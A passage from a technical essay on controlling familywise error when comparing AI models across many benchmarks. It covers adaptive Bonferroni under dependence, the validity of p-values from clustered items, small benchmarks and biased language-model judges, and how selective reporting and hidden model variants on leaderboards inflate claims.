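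An analyst willing to accept an error rate of 6% or 9% could instead run plain Bonferroni at that level, which guarantees that the error rate won't exceed it under any dependence among the p-values. An analyst with the item-level scores could also use max-T.

### Simulated blocks, pairs and shared noise

Gontscharuk simulated four kinds of dependence, using λ = 0.5, α = 0.05 and 100,000 repetitions for each setting.

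The first simulation has 100 comparisons, half of them true nulls, in 25 independent blocks of four. All measurements within a block have a correlation of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The FWER of adaptive Bonferroni was between 0.043 and 0.049 in every setting, and its power was the same as under near-independence. With 15 observations per comparison, adaptive Bonferroni found 44% of the real differences, while Holm found 37% and plain Bonferroni 34%.

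This is encouraging for a grid of models and benchmarks, but less so than the block size suggests. Each block contained only two true nulls, and dependence on the false nulls does no harm, so the simulation tested only dependence between pairs of true nulls. A benchmark on which eight models all tie with the baseline has much more shared noise.

Gontscharuk simulated comparisons between all pairs of groups, using 10 groups with 12 true nulls among 45 pairs, and 20 groups with 30 true nulls among 190 pairs. The FWER was between 0.022 and 0.050. It was highest when the real differences were large, because fewer of those differences had p-values above 0.5. No more than four groups were ever tied, so these simulations provide little evidence about a table in which most models are equally good.

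The third simulation resembles comparisons that share a baseline, with 100 comparisons, 50 of them true nulls, and every pair equally correlated. With two-sided tests, the FWER was above 0.05 for most correlations and within that limit only when the correlation was very low or very high. Gontscharuk attributes this to the variance of the estimate, which seems to increase with the correlation.

In the last simulation, all the p-values are dependent and the procedure still works. Each of fifty one-sided tests divides its own independent gap by a shared estimate of the noise. If that estimate is too low, all the test statistics are too far from zero, and false claims cluster. But a one-sided p-value is above 0.5 exactly when the gap is negative, and dividing by a positive number does not change the sign. The shared estimate therefore does not affect the count above 0.5, so a low noise estimate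 does not also loosen the significance threshold. With 20 to 50 true nulls, the FWER was between 0.041 and 0.044.

If an analyst pools the noise estimate across benchmarks, an error in that estimate leaves the number of p-values above λ unchanged only when the tests are one-sided and λ = 0.5. A two-sided p-value is above 0.5 when the gap is small relative to the noise estimate, so an error in the estimate would change the count.

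### Why many true nulls can replace independence

Gontscharuk also proved that adaptive Bonferroni controls the FWER in the limit under weak dependence. The version relevant here requires the share of true nulls with p-values at or below λ to settle at λ or lower as the number of true nulls grows. The individual p-values may still depend on one another.

The proof works like the earlier repair with an upper confidence bound. If the share settles, then for any small ε the plug-in estimate is at least (1 − ε)m0 with probability close to 1. The FWER is then at most α/(1 − ε) plus the probability that the estimate is below (1 − ε)m0. As the number of true nulls grows, ε and that probability can both shrink to zero, so the bound approaches α.

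Low estimates become too rare to matter, even if they coincide with small p-values, but only when there are a great many true nulls. With λ = 0.5 and 20 independent true nulls, the standard deviation of the estimate is 22% of the true number. It takes about 2,650 true nulls to be 99.5% sure that the estimate is no more than 5% too low. Even then, the bound is 0.05/0.95 + 0.005, or 5.8%, instead of 5% (computed). The theorem gives no guarantee for a family of 40 benchmarks.

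The condition does help distinguish the layouts. In a grid, it holds if the largest block's share of the true nulls shrinks to zero, so adding benchmarks helps. Gontscharuk shows that it also holds for comparisons of all pairs if the groups' data are independent, because two pairs rarely share a member when there are many groups. It fails with a shared baseline. In the example with 40 models, the share of p-values at or below 0.5 tends to Φ(U) as the number of models grows. This limit depends on the baseline's luck and is above 0.5 half the time.

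### An estimate that allows for blocks

Guo and Sarkar offer a guarantee for block dependence that holds in families of any size. If s is the size of the largest block, their estimate is

(W + s)/(1 − λ),

where W is again the number of p-values above λ. The ordinary plug-in estimate is the case s = 1. The p-values within a block may depend on one another in any way, but the blocks must be independent.

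The proof for independent true nulls starts by removing a comparison's own effect on the threshold. When the comparison's p-value and the others in its block are dependent, the proof has to remove the whole block's effect. It does this by treating all the block's p-values as zero, which can take up to s true nulls out of the count, and adding s makes up for them.

The remaining true nulls are still dependent within their own blocks. Guo and Sarkar therefore sort them into s groups, with at most one member of each block in any group. The members of a group are then independent, and the binomial average from the earlier proof applies to each group. An inequality between arithmetic and harmonic means combines the groups. The groups may differ in size by one, which costs a little, and a sufficiently high cut-off makes up for that. With b blocks, Guo and Sarkar require

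λ ≥ (2b + 3)^(−2/(b + 2)).

The minimum λ is 0.48 for 5 blocks, 0.51 for 6, 0.59 for 10 and 0.71 for 20 (computed), so the conventional λ = 0.5 is covered only up to five blocks. When s = 1, any λ between 0 and 1 is allowed.

The invented family has one model and 40 benchmarks, but suppose that the same 40 p-values came from a grid. The block-adapted estimate then gives these results (computed):

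| Grid | Largest block | λ | p-values above λ | Estimate of true nulls | Comparisons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 models, 5 benchmarks | 8 | 0.5 | 12 | 40.0 | 8 |
| 4 models, 10 benchmarks | 4 | 0.6 | 10 | 35.0 | 9 |
| 2 models, 20 benchmarks | 2 | 0.72 | 7 | 32.1 | 9 |

Holm rejects 10 hypotheses in every case and requires no assumption about the blocks. For five benchmarks, the estimated number of true nulls equals the size of the family, so the adaptive method gains nothing over plain Bonferroni. Smaller blocks mean more blocks, which requires a larger λ and makes each added unit raise the estimate by more. The method requires a family with many blocks, all small, and a large share of strong real differences.

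A single large block can make the adaptive correction stricter than plain Bonferroni. Suppose ten of the 40 comparisons are translations of one benchmark and the other 30 are separate. There are then 31 blocks, so λ must be at least 0.78. Six p-values lie above 0.78, so the estimate of true nulls is (6 + 10)/0.22, or about 73. Only 6 comparisons pass, fewer than under plain Bonferroni (computed). Averaging the ten languages into one score before testing would be better. That leaves 31 independent comparisons, but they can't show in which language the models differ.

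Guo and Sarkar compared the two estimates in simulations with 100 comparisons, half of them true nulls, in blocks of 2, 4, 10 or 20. With moderate or large blocks, the error rate exceeded the 5% limit at some correlations under the ordinary estimate but stayed within it under the block-adapted one. With small blocks and a low λ, the error rate slightly exceeded 5% under both, which appears to conflict with Gontscharuk's result for blocks of four. Part of this excess must be simulation error, because each block of two had one true null and one real difference, so the true nulls were independent and the ordinary proof guarantees control. Guo and Sarkar used 2,000 repetitions, which gives a standard error of about half a percentage point for a rate of 5%. Gontscharuk's 100,000 repetitions reduce that to less than a tenth of a point, so they are the better evidence for blocks of four. For blocks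 of 10 and 20, with five or ten true nulls each, only Guo and Sarkar's results are available, and the failures they report are what the feedback would produce.

### A lower cut-off

The choice of λ determines how strongly the estimate is affected by shared noise. Blanchard and Roquain prefer λ = α mainly because of simulations of FDR procedures. These used 100 one-sided tests with equal correlations between all pairs, and 100,000 repetitions for each setting. When the tests were independent, plug-in BH with λ = 0.5 had the highest power of the procedures they compared, but under positive correlation its FDR could exceed the target by a large factor. With λ = α = 0.05, the FDR stayed below the target or only slightly above it. The same was true in further simulations with correlations near 1, with nearly all nulls true, with 20 or 10,000 comparisons, and with targets of 1% and 10%.

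These results do not carry over directly to the FWER. BH multiplies its threshold by the number of rejections, so underestimating the number of true nulls affects it more than it affects adaptive Bonferroni. This is why identical p-values greatly inflate the FDR of plug-in BH with λ = 0.5 but do not inflate the FWER of adaptive Bonferroni.

Still, the lower cut-off also helps adaptive Bonferroni in the shared-baseline example. With 40 true nulls, one-sided tests and λ = 0.05, the FWER is just under 5% at a correlation of 0.2, about 4% at 0.5, about 2% at 0.8 and 4.75% at 1 (all computed as before). When the baseline scores two standard deviations low by chance, we expect fewer than one of the 40 p-values to be above 0.5 but about 25 to be above 0.05. The estimate of true nulls therefore falls much less with the lower cut-off, and the threshold rises only from about 0.0012 to 0.0018.

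In the invented family, λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5 both lead to 12 rejections, so the lower cut-off loses none. An analyst who wants to use adaptive Bonferroni and cannot rule out some shared noise should therefore prefer λ = 0.05. This recommendation rests on simulations and one worked model rather than a theorem. It should not be relied on everywhere, because when the tests share a noise estimate, the count is stable only at λ = 0.5.

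### Other estimates of the null proportion

Work on estimating the null proportion under dependence mostly asks whether the estimate is right on average. For adaptive Bonferroni, that is not enough.

*Improved null proportion estimators for multiple discrete tests with plug-in FDR control* (2023) studies tests that can produce only certain p-values, as tests on right-or-wrong scores do. In its simulations, dependence between tests barely changed the median estimates of the null proportion but made the FDR and power more variable. The FDR stayed well below 5%, largely because p-values from discrete tests tend to be larger than uniform ones.

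*Estimation of Proportion of Null Hypotheses Under Dependence* (Das, 2024) did find a shift in the average estimate. The simulations used 1,000 comparisons and an estimate without the added 1. In one setting, the comparisons formed 200 blocks of five, with equal correlations inside each block. When 98% of the nulls were true, the average estimate was about 91%. With ten blocks of 100, it was 90% or 91%. For smaller null proportions, such as 50% or 70%, the estimates were close to the true proportion.

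Dependence alone cannot explain this shift, because it does not change the average estimate when λ is fixed. Das used two versions of the estimate that choose λ from the data and cap the result at 100%. When 98% of the nulls are true, the cap lowers most overestimates but leaves underestimates unchanged, so a larger spread lowers the average. Choosing λ from the data and capping the estimate are both unsafe for adaptive Bonferroni, because its proof requires a fixed λ and an uncapped estimate.

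In another model, each observation carries over part of the previous one, and the estimates were too high. When half the nulls were true, the estimated share averaged about 69% under moderate dependence and 98% under strong dependence. However, the model as Das defines it also makes the noise more variable as the dependence increases. If the tests assume a variance of 1, this alone produces too many p-values near 1 and so raises the estimate. In that case, the high estimates don't show that this kind of dependence is harmless.

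*Estimation of the complexity of a network under a Gaussian graphical model* (2026) applies Schweder and Spjotvoll's estimator to dependent p-values to estimate how many pairs of variables in a network are directly linked. Its estimate of the number of true nulls tends to be too high, which is the safe direction here. But its validity depends on the distribution of the observed p-values settling as the number of tests grows, which is the same kind of condition that Gontscharuk's theorem requires.

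*On adaptive procedures controlling the familywise error rate* supports its wider class of estimates under positive dependence only with simulations. Guo and Sarkar's adaptive Holm and Hochberg procedures have a proof for some types of positive dependence, but an analyst whose comparisons share a baseline would have to show that the p-values have one of those types.

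## Whether each p-value is valid

Adaptive Bonferroni needs valid p-values, even when they are independent. If a test gives p-values that are too small for true nulls, false claims become more likely under any correction. The plug-in estimate of the number of true nulls is then also too low, which makes adaptive Bonferroni more lenient. If the p-values are too large, the estimate is too high, which only reduces power.

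### What understated standard errors do

Suppose that all 40 comparisons in a family are independent true nulls, and that the analyst's standard errors are too small by a factor of 1.5. The z-scores then have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. With two-sided tests, about 35% of the p-values exceed 0.5 instead of 50%, and the plug-in estimate averages about 30 instead of 42. The table gives results for several factors, computed with the number of p-values above 0.5 set to its average.

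| True standard error divided by reported one | p-values above 0.5 | Estimate of true nulls | FWER, plain Bonferroni | FWER, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 42 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 43% | 36 | 25% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 30 | 72% | 77% |
| 2 | 26% | 23 | 99% | Above 99% |

Invalid p-values cause most of the failure, since plain Bonferroni fails almost as badly as the adaptive version. Corrections for many comparisons are very sensitive to inflated z-scores because they rely on extreme values. If z-scores are 1.5 times too large, a true null's p-value falls below 0.05 about four times as often as it should, but below Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00125 about 25 times as often.

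Even if only five of the 40 standard errors are too small by a factor of 1.5, the FWER is about 18% under either correction (computed). The plug-in estimate barely changes in that case, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

### Items that come in groups

The usual standard error treats items as independent draws, but reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about each passage, and multilingual ones translate each question into several languages. If a model does unexpectedly well on one question about a passage, it will probably do well on the others, so the benchmark contains less independent information than the same number of unrelated questions would.

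Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such benchmarks. For a comparison of two models, subtract the average gap d̄ from each item's difference dᵢ and add up the results within each passage. Then square these sums, add them over all passages, take the square root and divide by the number of items n:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ over passages (Σ over items in the passage (dᵢ − d̄))² ).

If the differences within a passage tend to have the same sign, their sum is large and so is the standard error. If they are unrelated, the standard error is close to the usual one. The formula assumes that the passages are independent of each other.

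On real data from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error by a factor of 3.05 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage. Mandujano Reyes simulated 250 groups of 8 to 24 questions and found average factors of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 as the grouping became stronger.

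These factors are for a single model's average score, so they do not apply directly to the table above. Subtracting the baseline's score removes whatever makes a passage hard for both models, so the factor for a gap between two models may be smaller, but it can still matter. For groups of k items whose differences have a correlation of ρ, the factor is √(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ten items per group, a correlation of 0.14 gives a factor of 1.5 (computed).

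Repeated answers cause the same problem. If an analyst samples four answers to each question and treats them as separate items, the standard error is too small. In Miller's example, where a question's chance of a correct answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the standard error for one model's score is too small by a factor of 1.4 (computed). Averaging the answers to each question before calculating the standard error avoids this.

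A statistical model with random effects for groups and questions can replace the clustered formula, but it can make p-values too small or too large. In an early version of the simulation, Mandujano Reyes fitted such a model to weakly grouped data, and it estimated the group effect at zero, so the p-values did not account for the grouping. On the MMLU-Pro data, a version with effects for subjects but not for individual questions gave a standard error of 0.0157 for each gap, compared with 0.0130 for the full version. Omitting the question effects makes p-values too large because it discards the benefit of testing both AI models on the same questions.

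### Benchmarks with few items

The z-test's normal approximation can be acceptable at the 5% level but much worse at the smaller thresholds that corrections use. Suppose two equally good models answer 30 right-or-wrong items and disagree on each with probability 0.4. The z-test gives a p-value of 0.05 or less in 6.7% of cases, and a p-value of 0.00125 or less, the Bonferroni threshold for 40 comparisons, in 0.37% of cases, about three times the intended rate. With 40 such benchmarks, plain Bonferroni's FWER would be about 14%. Using Student's t instead of the normal distribution accounts for uncertainty in the standard error and lowers the 0.37% to about 0.13% (all figures computed).

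Arawjo tested p-value methods on simulated evaluations with 20 to 100 items. At the 5% level, the paired t-test rejected 2.8% of true nulls with right-or-wrong scores and 4.9% with continuous scores. A simple bootstrap rejected 6.6% with continuous scores. A bootstrap that rescales each resample by its own standard error rejected an average of 6.2% with right-or-wrong scores and 19% in the worst setting.

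These simulations support the t-test over the bootstrap, but only at the 5% level. With 300 repetitions per setting, a correct test would produce fewer than one p-value below 0.00125 on average, so the simulations cannot show whether a test is reliable at that threshold.

Bowyer and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method in 2025 for comparing two models on small right-or-wrong benchmarks. Arawjo reports that it performs worse beyond about 125 items, and that an older interval by Bonett and Price has better worst-case coverage and is much faster to compute. The Bayesian method may therefore be a poor default when some benchmarks in the family have 30 items and others have thousands.

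### Scores from a language-model judge

When a language model grades the answers, it may score one of the two models too highly, for example because its answers are longer. This bias shifts the measured gap between the models, so no correction to the standard error can remove it. Adding more items makes a false positive more likely, because the standard error shrinks while the bias remains.

Suppose a judge's bias adds one standard error to the gap on each of 40 independent true nulls. The computed FWER is then about 41% for plain Bonferroni and 49% for adaptive Bonferroni. With four times as many items, the same bias equals two standard errors, and the computed FWER for plain Bonferroni is 99%.

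A judge's agreement with human graders does not measure this bias, though analysts often cite it to justify using the judge. Arawjo simulated biased judges and ran ordinary tests on their raw scores. With right-or-wrong scores, the false positive rate fell as agreement rose, but was still about 37% when Cohen's kappa was 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers conventionally call a value above 0.8 almost perfect. With ratings from 1 to 5, the false positive rate was highest when agreement, by most measures, was between 0.80 and 0.90. It returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99.

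Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which six language models graded 860 essays by English learners on four topics. The models' average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), and the differences for three of the six pairs of topics remained significant after Holm's correction. Trained human raters' scores for the same essays did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Many reviewers would have accepted the level of agreement between the models and the human raters, a kappa of 0.66.

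The remedy is to have humans grade a random subset of the items, estimate the judge's error from that subset and subtract it. The standard error must include the uncertainty in this estimate. Arawjo implements this with prediction-powered inference. In the essay example, the p-value became 0.31. Across 300 random choices of which essays to grade by hand, the corrected test found a difference in 5.0% of cases.

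This costs a great deal of precision. If N items have judge scores, L of them also have human grades, and the two kinds of score have a squared correlation of ρ², the corrected comparison is worth about

L / (1 − ρ²(1 − L/N))

hand-graded items. With 300 judged items, 30 human grades and ρ² = 0.4, that is 47. The human sample must be random, and nobody should have used those items to tune the judge.

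### Tests with few possible p-values

Exact tests avoid the normal approximation, and their p-values are valid at any sample size, but on small benchmarks these p-values are often much too large. The exact McNemar test compares two models on items scored right or wrong, using only the items that exactly one model gets right. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be right on such an item.

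With six disagreements, only four p-values are possible:

| Split | Probability for a true null | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3–3 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 4–2 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 5–1 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 6–0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The p-value exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.78, so such a true null adds an average of 0.78/0.5 = 1.56 to the plug-in estimate, instead of 1. If a family has 20 of them and all the other p-values are near zero, the estimate averages about 33 instead of 22 (computed). None of the 20 can pass, because their smallest possible p-value, 0.03, is far above any threshold the procedure would use, yet they make it harder for the other comparisons to pass. An exact p-value below 0.00125 requires at least 11 disagreements.

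A common way to make the test less strict is to use the mid-p-value, which subtracts half the probability of the observed result from the exact p-value. Arawjo recommends it for comparing two models on right-or-wrong items. In the simulations at the 5% level, the exact test rejected 0.3% of true nulls with 20 items and 1.8% with 100. The mid-p version rejected 0.9% and 3.2%.

The mid-p-value, however, is not guaranteed to be valid. If two models disagree on ten items and one of them is right on all ten, the exact p-value is 0.00195 and the mid-p-value is 0.00098. The mid-p-value falls below Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00125, although equally good models produce a split this lopsided in 0.195% of cases with ten disagreements. Using mid-p-values in the plug-in estimate is also unsafe. With six disagreements, the mid-p-value exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.31, so a true null adds only 0.62 to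 the estimate on average (computed).

*A unified class of null proportion estimators with plug-in FDR control* (Döhler and Meah, 2023) corrects the estimate instead of the p-values. Let νᵢ be the probability that the p-value of comparison i exceeds λ if its null is true. For the exact McNemar test, νᵢ depends only on the number of disagreements. Each p-value above λ adds 1/νᵢ to the estimate instead of 1/(1 − λ), and the added one contributes 1 divided by the smallest νᵢ. In the example of 20 true nulls with six disagreements each, the estimate averages 21.3 (computed). The exact p-values still decide which comparisons pass.

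Döhler and Meah prove that their estimates control the FDR when the p-values are independent. The result extends to the FWER because they also show that, when a true null's p-value is set to zero, the average of one over the estimate is at most 1/m0. The earlier proof for adaptive Bonferroni needs this same inequality, and its other steps are unchanged.

An analyst who has the item scores can therefore remove this source of lost power without a new assumption about dependence. The calculation needs the number of disagreements on each benchmark, so a table of p-values alone is not enough.

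### One-sided tests and randomised p-values

In a one-sided test, a benchmark on which the new model is clearly worse counts as a true null. Its p-value is near 1, so it adds 2 to the plug-in estimate of true nulls when λ = 0.5. Suppose a new model ties with its baseline on 20 benchmarks, clearly wins on 10 and clearly loses on 10. With one-sided tests, the estimate averages 42, which is more than the 40 benchmarks tested, so adaptive Bonferroni is slightly stricter than plain Bonferroni. With two-sided tests, the losses count as real differences and have tiny p-values, so the estimate averages 22 (both averages are computed).

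Two-sided tests are usually the simplest solution. For one-sided tests, Hoang and Dickhaus (2021), in *On the usage of randomized p-values in the Schweder–Spjøtvoll estimator*, replace the p-values with partly random ones when estimating the number of true nulls:

1. Choose a number c between 0 and 1.
2. If a p-value is below c, divide it by c.
3. Otherwise, replace it with a random number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.
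4. Calculate the estimate from the new values, but compare the original p-values with the resulting threshold.

A p-value near 1 becomes a random number that exceeds 0.5 half the time, so a clear loss adds 1 to the estimate on average instead of 2. A tiny p-value usually stays small after the division. For one-sided z-tests and t-tests, the new values are valid p-values for any c.

In one of their examples, 70% of 1,000 nulls are true, and the tested quantity lies one standard error inside the null for each true null. The ordinary estimate averages 118% of the family (computed), which is useless. With the best choice of c, about 0.33, the estimate averages 75%. When every true null is an exact tie, the original, unrandomised p-values give the least biased estimate. Randomisation also lowers the variance of the estimate when the z-scores have a correlation of 0.5, because the random numbers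 are independent.

The drawback is that results depend on the random draw. If the invented p-values came from one-sided tests and were randomised with c = 0.5, the number above 0.5 would still average 12, because the large p-values are already evenly spread. But the number would be higher in about 39% of draws, and in those draws at most 10 comparisons would pass instead of 12 (computed).

Averaging the reciprocal of the estimate over many draws, as Döhler and Meah do for discrete tests, makes the result practically reproducible. The FWER guarantee still holds if the true nulls are independent and the analyst fixes c in advance, because the earlier proof requires only that the other true nulls contribute enough to the count. Hoang and Dickhaus suggest choosing c from the data, but the earlier proof does not cover that.

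### Counting only part of the range

Another way to handle excess p-values near 1 is to ignore them. Gao and Roquain (2026), in *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection*, discuss an estimator that counts only the p-values between λ and a second cut-off μ. The estimate is that count plus one, divided by μ − λ. In the invented family, nine p-values lie between 0.5 and 0.9, so the estimate is 10/0.4 = 25, which again results in 12 rejections.

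The conditions are stricter than for the ordinary estimate. The procedure controls the FDR if the p-values are independent, those of the true nulls are exactly uniform, and the rejection threshold does not exceed λ. By the same argument as before, adaptive Bonferroni with this estimate also controls the FWER under these conditions. Its threshold is always below λ if λ is at least α.

The p-values of true nulls must be uniform because the count leaves out any true null with a p-value above μ. An exact test with six disagreements cannot give a p-value between 0.7 and 0.95, so an estimate based on that interval would be 1/0.25 = 4, however many such true nulls there were.

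One-sided tests meet the condition only if the null is an exact tie and a loss counts as a real difference. If the null is instead "no better than the baseline", a clear loss is a true null, but its p-value is far from uniform. The interval estimate is therefore unsuitable for many of the benchmark families that have too many large p-values.

### What a histogram can show

A histogram of all the p-values is a quick check. If the p-values are valid and continuous, it should show a flat layer with a peak on the left. The shape of the right half suggests the following:

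| Right half of the histogram | Possible causes | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Valid p-values, or understated standard errors | About right, or too low |
| Falls towards 1 | Small real differences, or understated standard errors | Too high, or too low |
| Rises towards 1 | Overstated standard errors, or one-sided tests with losses | Too high |
| Spike at 1 | Exact tests with few disagreements | Too high |

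A p-value histogram that is flat on the right is weaker evidence of validity than it looks. In the example with standard errors too small by a factor of 1.5, the expected numbers of p-values in the four quarters of the range from 0 to 1 are 18, 8, 7 and 7. A family with 28 valid true nulls and 12 large real differences would give 19, 7, 7 and 7 (both computed). The two histograms are nearly the same, but every claimed difference in the first family is false.

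With 40 comparisons, chance can also hide a real pattern or create a false one. The invented family has 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3 p-values in the five bins of width 0.1 above 0.5, which is unusually even. If 12 p-values fell at random across these bins, there would be a 35% chance (computed) that at least one bin held five or more, about twice the expected 2.4, so a modest slope or spike in such a small family is only weak evidence of a real pattern.

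Some statisticians estimate the distribution of the true nulls' test statistics from the data instead of assuming it. In *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, Roquain and Verzelen (2019) show that, for independent normal measurements with an unknown mean and variance, a procedure can match the FDR control and power of one that knows the null distribution only if real differences are rare in a large family. They consider the usual methods questionable when real differences make up, say, 10% of the tests. Benchmark families are often small and contain many real differences, so this approach is unlikely to repair their p-values.

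The item scores allow a better check. Arawjo created true nulls from real benchmark data by randomly swapping the two models' scores on each item. An analyst can do this thousands of times on a single benchmark and count how often the test gives a p-value below the threshold the analysis will use. If items come in groups, the swap must apply to a whole group, because swapping items separately would destroy the correlation the check is meant to detect. Detecting a judge's bias requires human grades, because swapping gives each model the benefit of that bias equally often.

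## Whether comparisons or settings were chosen after seeing results

Valid, independent p-values can still mislead if someone later chooses which ones to publish. Developers are most likely to leave out unimpressive results, which are the ones the plug-in estimate counts.

### Omitted benchmarks

Suppose a developer runs 40 comparisons, all independent true nulls, and reports only those with p below 0.5. About 20 appear in the report, none above λ = 0.5, so a reader who applies adaptive Bonferroni estimates (0 + 1)/(1 − 0.5) = 2 true nulls and uses a threshold of 0.05/2 = 0.025. The reader avoids a false claim only if all 40 original p-values are above 0.025, so the FWER is 1 − 0.975^40, or about 0.64.

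| Correction | Threshold | FWER (computed) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Bonferroni, reported comparisons | 0.025 | 64% |
| Bonferroni, about 20 reported comparisons | 0.0025 | 10% |
| Bonferroni, all 40 comparisons | 0.00125 | 5% |

Omitting a comparison lowers Bonferroni's divisor by 1, but if the comparison's p-value is above 0.5, it also lowers the plug-in estimate of true nulls by 2. In the invented family, if the developer omitted the twelve benchmarks with p-values above 0.5, adaptive Bonferroni would reject 15 comparisons instead of 12, and plain Bonferroni would reject 10 instead of 8.

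Plain Bonferroni loses this advantage when selection is more severe. If the developer reports only p-values below 0.05, about two of the 40 true nulls appear in the report. The FWER is then about 70% for Bonferroni over the reported comparisons and 64% for the adaptive version (computed).

The effect of an omission also depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. In a one-sided test, p is below 0.5 when the new model is ahead, so the example describes a developer who leaves out every benchmark on which the new model trails. With two-sided tests, the same omission would not raise the FWER if the noise in a true null's gap is symmetric around zero, because the direction of the gap is then unrelated to its size and the remaining p-values are still uniform. The report would still make the new model look better overall than it is.

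In time series research, the choice of datasets can change which method looks best. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. By choosing four datasets, the number most studies report, they could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately bad method that deletes the first quarter of every series before comparing them. It beat the baseline on all 20 hand-picked datasets.

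These studies show how selection can affect results, but they don't measure how often AI developers select results this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of it by estimating models' capabilities once from 9 benchmarks that frontier laboratories report and again from 10 that they don't. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report them strategically. But the test was coarse, because it counted a benchmark as reported if any laboratory had published a score on it even once. It could easily miss a laboratory that leaves out its own weak results.

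### The best of several variants

A developer can also report every benchmark but choose which version of the model to report for each one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the team behind Llama 4 "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Each p-value in such a table is too small because it is the smallest of several.

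Suppose a developer has five variants, all exactly as good as the baseline, and reports the highest-scoring one on each of 40 separate benchmarks. All the scores have independent noise of equal size, and the tests are one-sided. Each reported p-value has a 1/6 chance of being above 0.5, because this happens only when the baseline scores highest of the six models. The plug-in estimate is then about 15, compared with 42 without this selection. The FWER is about 43% for adaptive Bonferroni and 20% for plain Bonferroni (computed with the number of p-values above 0.5 set to its average).

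Choosing one variant by its average score and reporting it on every benchmark distorts the individual comparisons much less. The chance gains in its average are spread over 40 results, and the FWER is between 7% and 8% under either correction (computed). A claim about the average score itself would still need a correction for choosing among five variants.

If the developer discloses the number of variants, k, a reader can correct for the selection by multiplying the smallest p-value on each benchmark by k, up to a maximum of 1. By the union bound, the result is a valid p-value however the variants' scores depend on one another. The results stay independent across separate benchmarks, so adaptive Bonferroni applies. If every p-value in the invented family were the best of five, 5 comparisons would pass under either the plain or the adaptive correction (computed).

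Prompts and other settings create the same problem when a developer tunes them on the benchmark's own items. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that starts after tuning, with a fixed shortlist of configurations and a separate pool of items. The method repeatedly splits this pool in two, uses one part to weight the configurations and scores the weighted result on the other. In experiments with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, reporting the winning configuration's score could overstate performance and change whether a tuned configuration appeared better than the default.

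### Evidence from leaderboards

The best-documented case of private variants comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers. In a sample of votes from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Providers could see the variants' scores before choosing which model to make public.

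They also submitted models of their own. Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a provider can exploit this noise by choosing the higher score. If the published intervals of about ±21 points are 95% intervals, the higher score from two identical copies overstates the model's true score by about 6 points on average, and the highest from 27 copies overstates it by about 21 (computed assuming independent noise).

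The two sides disagree more about a simulation. Singh and colleagues give the gain as about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for 10 in another. Arena objects that the result depends on an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes the effect of finding a truly better variant with the effect of finding a lucky one. Arena is right to separate these for error control, because only luck leads to false claims. Neither side's figure measures what Meta gained, because Meta's private scores are not public.

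Arena still allows private variants. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, treats a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. New votes reduce the effect of luck, but a benchmark with a fixed set of items gets no such new data.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants could have been tried before a published lead is no longer statistically significant. That number depends on how similar the variants are, since choosing among identical variants gives no advantage. A false claim is most likely when every variant is exactly as good as the comparison model. In the paper's illustrative scenarios, 27 related variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, a one-sided z-score of about 2.3 to 2.8 instead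 of 1.64 (computed).

An outsider cannot easily guess how similar the models' results are. For five fine-tuned versions of one small model, the correlation between answers pooled over all items was about 0.9, but the correlation between the average scores that a leaderboard would rank was only 0.46. One benchmark, GSM8K, had 9% of the items but contributed 91% of the noise in the average. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the other benchmark, MMLU, instead of single items, the correlation between average scores rose to 0.92.

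They then examined 394 leads of one model over the next-ranked model from another provider on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three were significant even without a correction, and the median z-score was 0.17. Hidden selection therefore hardly matters for most neighbouring ranks, because their differences weren't significant to begin with. It does matter for leads such as the one at the top of the table, which has a z-score of 2.61 and stays significant under Bonferroni with at most 11 variants. A lead with a z-score of 3.01 on a later version of the leaderboard stayed significant with 27 variants under every adjustment they tried.

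Selection also occurs without private testing, because a model's place at the top of a public leaderboard is partly due to luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this effect by resampling a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models again and measuring how much the new winner's score exceeds the same model's score on the original tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, it was 0.90 points for the two leaders among 173 models. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of the increases were smaller than 0.90 points.

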